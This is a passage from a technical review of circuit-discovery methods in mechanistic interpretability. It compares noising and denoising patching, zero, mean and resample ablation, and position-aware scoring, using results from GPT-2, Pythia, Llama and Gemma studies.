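Both prompts contain the template, so patching never provides that measurement. It can reveal a different interaction, between the patched component and everything else that differs between the prompts. Let Y(p, q) be the logit difference when the model runs on prompt p with the component's activation taken from prompt q, and let c be the clean prompt and a the altered one. Researchers can patch in two directions:

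noising effect = Y(c, c) − Y(c, a),

denoising effect = Y(a, c) − Y(a, a).

Noising damages a clean run, and denoising repairs an altered one. If the component's effect simply added to everything else, the two would be equal. Their difference is the interaction:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the denoising and noising effects of every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI prompt pairs with unrelated names. The head with the largest denoising effect, a "name mover" that copies the answer to the output, had a denoising effect of 2.575 and an interaction of −2.281. Its noising effect was therefore only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The induction heads and others that detect the repeated name had denoising effects near zero and sizeable noising effects. Restoring one of them in a run on the altered prompt does almost nothing, because that prompt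 has no repeated name to detect. Measuring only one of the two effects would have missed part of the circuit.

The interaction is roughly the product of how much the component changes, how much the rest of the model changes, and how curved the later computation is, so it is small when the prompts are very similar. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the altered prompt swapped the names, but only 0.509 when it used unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15. Using similar prompts makes the two rankings agree more closely, but it also hides the induction heads.

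Backup heads are one possible source of interaction. When researchers ablate the name movers, these heads do part of their job, so the damage looks small. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, prevent this by fixing some later components at their original values during the patch. Scored alone, the name movers had a noising effect of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. With the later components fixed, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 compared with 0.60. Compensation isn't the whole explanation, because *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found that three of the four backups most like name movers had almost the same effect whether or not the name movers were ablated.

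### Three definitions of background

Ablation often uses no matched prompt, so researchers have to choose what replaces the component's activation. Write a head's output on prompt x as

h(x) = μ + δ(x),

where μ is its average over some reference prompts and δ(x) is what is particular to x. Suppose that, along one direction, the average is 4, the clean prompt gives 5 and an altered prompt gives 3.

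| Ablation | Replacement | Change from the clean value | What stays as background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −5 | Nothing from this head |
| Mean | 4 | −1 | Whatever is constant over the reference prompts |
| Resample | 3 | −2 | Whatever the clean and altered prompts share |

Resample ablation is the same operation as noising. Mean ablation is the closest of the three to a bias model, because the average for each template and position is the best prediction from template and position alone. Like a bias model, it depends on the data used to fit it. Wang and colleagues averaged over about seven prompts per template, which probably left traces of particular names in the average. Zero ablation removes the background too, so *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in reasoning models, treats a large effect only as evidence that the model depends on the heads in some way.

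Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much such choices matter for the IOI circuit in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Faithfulness means the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%, using mean ablation of whole heads. Resample ablation gave lower scores. Ablating individual edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another, gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% when the ablation was also specific to token positions. Increasing the number of prompts in the average also raised faithfulness.

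The choice of ablation can also decide which edges belong to a circuit. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves that information intact and the edge is not part of the circuit, whereas zero ablation destroys it and the edge has to be included. Three discovery algorithms based on resampling had appeared to fail on this model because the reference circuit was based on zero ablation. When compared with a reference based on resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

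Newer tests give mixed results on how serious this is. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to find the IOI backup heads by ablating one head at a time. The area under the ROC curve was 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with mean ablation. The paper's own method scores heads while other heads are ablated, and it reached 0.941–0.974 across all the replacements tested. Some of the sensitivity to the choice of replacement therefore comes from ignoring interactions between heads.

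Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed circuits for six tasks from five models and measured the loss of accuracy. For circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between attention layers), the losses under zero and mean ablation agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.97. Miller and colleagues instead tested faithfulness by removing everything outside the circuit. That test runs most of the model on replacement values, so its results should depend more on what those values are.

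### Circuits for rare and common words

Token frequency is a good test of whether different circuits perform different computations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had five Pythia models copy a token from an earlier sequence. For example, given A B C D … A B C, the answer is D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control set that mixed the bands, and extracted 75 circuits with an algorithm based on resample ablation.

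The circuits depended slightly on frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. Makou and colleagues then took the edges that appeared in only one band's circuits and added them to the core shared by all. If those edges were specialised for frequency, they should have raised accuracy mainly on their own band. The table shows the gain on that band, then the gain on the others.

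| Model | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.304 / 0.282 | 0.401 / 0.386 | 0.127 / 0.127 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450 / 0.434 | 0.361 / 0.293 | 0.001 / 0.002 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.513 / 0.485 | 0.427 / 0.358 | 0.001 / 0.001 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 / 0.733 | 0.141 / 0.093 | 0.004 / 0.003 |

With resampling, the edges helped other bands almost as much as their own. Only about 1% of the edges recurred in all three extractions from the same band, so most seem to be artifacts of the search. Someone who compared only the circuit diagrams could have reported separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

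Makou and colleagues attribute even the small advantage on the edges' own band to resample ablation, because the advantage was statistically significant only with that method. This is less convincing, since in the three biggest models the advantage was larger under mean ablation, though too variable to be significant. Zero ablation left those models barely able to do the task, so it gives a usable comparison only in Pythia-160M, where the advantage did vanish.

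### Averaging over positions

Most automatic methods give each edge one score for the whole prompt, which can hide an edge or exaggerate its importance. An edge that scores +6 at one position and −6 at another totals zero and drops out of the circuit. An edge that scores 1 at each of ten positions totals 10 and outranks one that scores 8 at the single position that determines the model's output. The circuit also includes each selected edge at every position, so it merges whatever the edge does at different positions.

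Haklay, Orgad and colleagues measured both cancellation and exaggeration on IOI in GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025). To measure cancellation, they ranked the edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The two rankings differed in 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the data. To measure exaggeration, they ranked the edges by the sum of each edge's absolute scores and by its largest absolute score. These rankings differed in 17.5% of the top edges, compared with 3.6% for the same method on different subsets.

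Their own method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores the attention connections that carry information between positions, by estimating the effect of taking one query, key or value vector from the altered prompt. (Attention compares queries with keys to decide how much of each value to use.) On a task about choosing a later year, the method found circuits that were as faithful as the usual ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges.

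Natural prompts vary in length, so the seventh token of one may not correspond to the seventh token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide prompts into labelled spans. In sentences about how long something lasted, for example, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject". A language model can write the labels, but it did better when it was also given information on which tokens most affected the model under study. It then separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as human experts had, instead of putting all four in one span, and the small circuits became more faithful.

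Circuits based on spans also reached high faithfulness on IOI and a test of gender bias, in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, at much smaller sizes than ordinary circuits. But the method adds up scores within each span, so scores can still cancel there, and the spans must come in the same order in every prompt. The circuit also keeps position as part of the explanation, rather than removing it as a nuisance.

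### What the subtraction leaves in

Matched prompts cancel what is the same in two activations, but they don't exclude components that do general-purpose work. A component that every task needs will still respond to the changed fact, so patching will select it. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLP blocks hurt that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were heads, one of which was an attention sink.

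Smaller units gave more specific circuits. With individual MLP neurons, the difference rose to 29.4 points, but the neurons varied so much between prompts that a task's common circuit covered only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B were similar. For IOI, removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half the prompts left accuracy at 100%, whereas removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the template, but these features can't encode only the template, because a feature with the same activation on both matched prompts would have scored zero.

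*Slaying the Hydra* corrects for general-purpose components when it scores a circuit. It measures how much removing the circuit damages the target task, then subtracts the average damage to other tasks. This "net" score helps compare circuits, but like subtracting a random network's average score, it doesn't show which components to leave out.

None of these circuit studies first fits a separate model of template, position or token frequency, freezes it, and looks for a circuit in what remains. One obstacle is that the rest of the network doesn't make a fixed contribution that such a model could learn. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, replacing the 118 heads outside the IOI circuit with their activations from the altered prompt lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's own heads had already been replaced.
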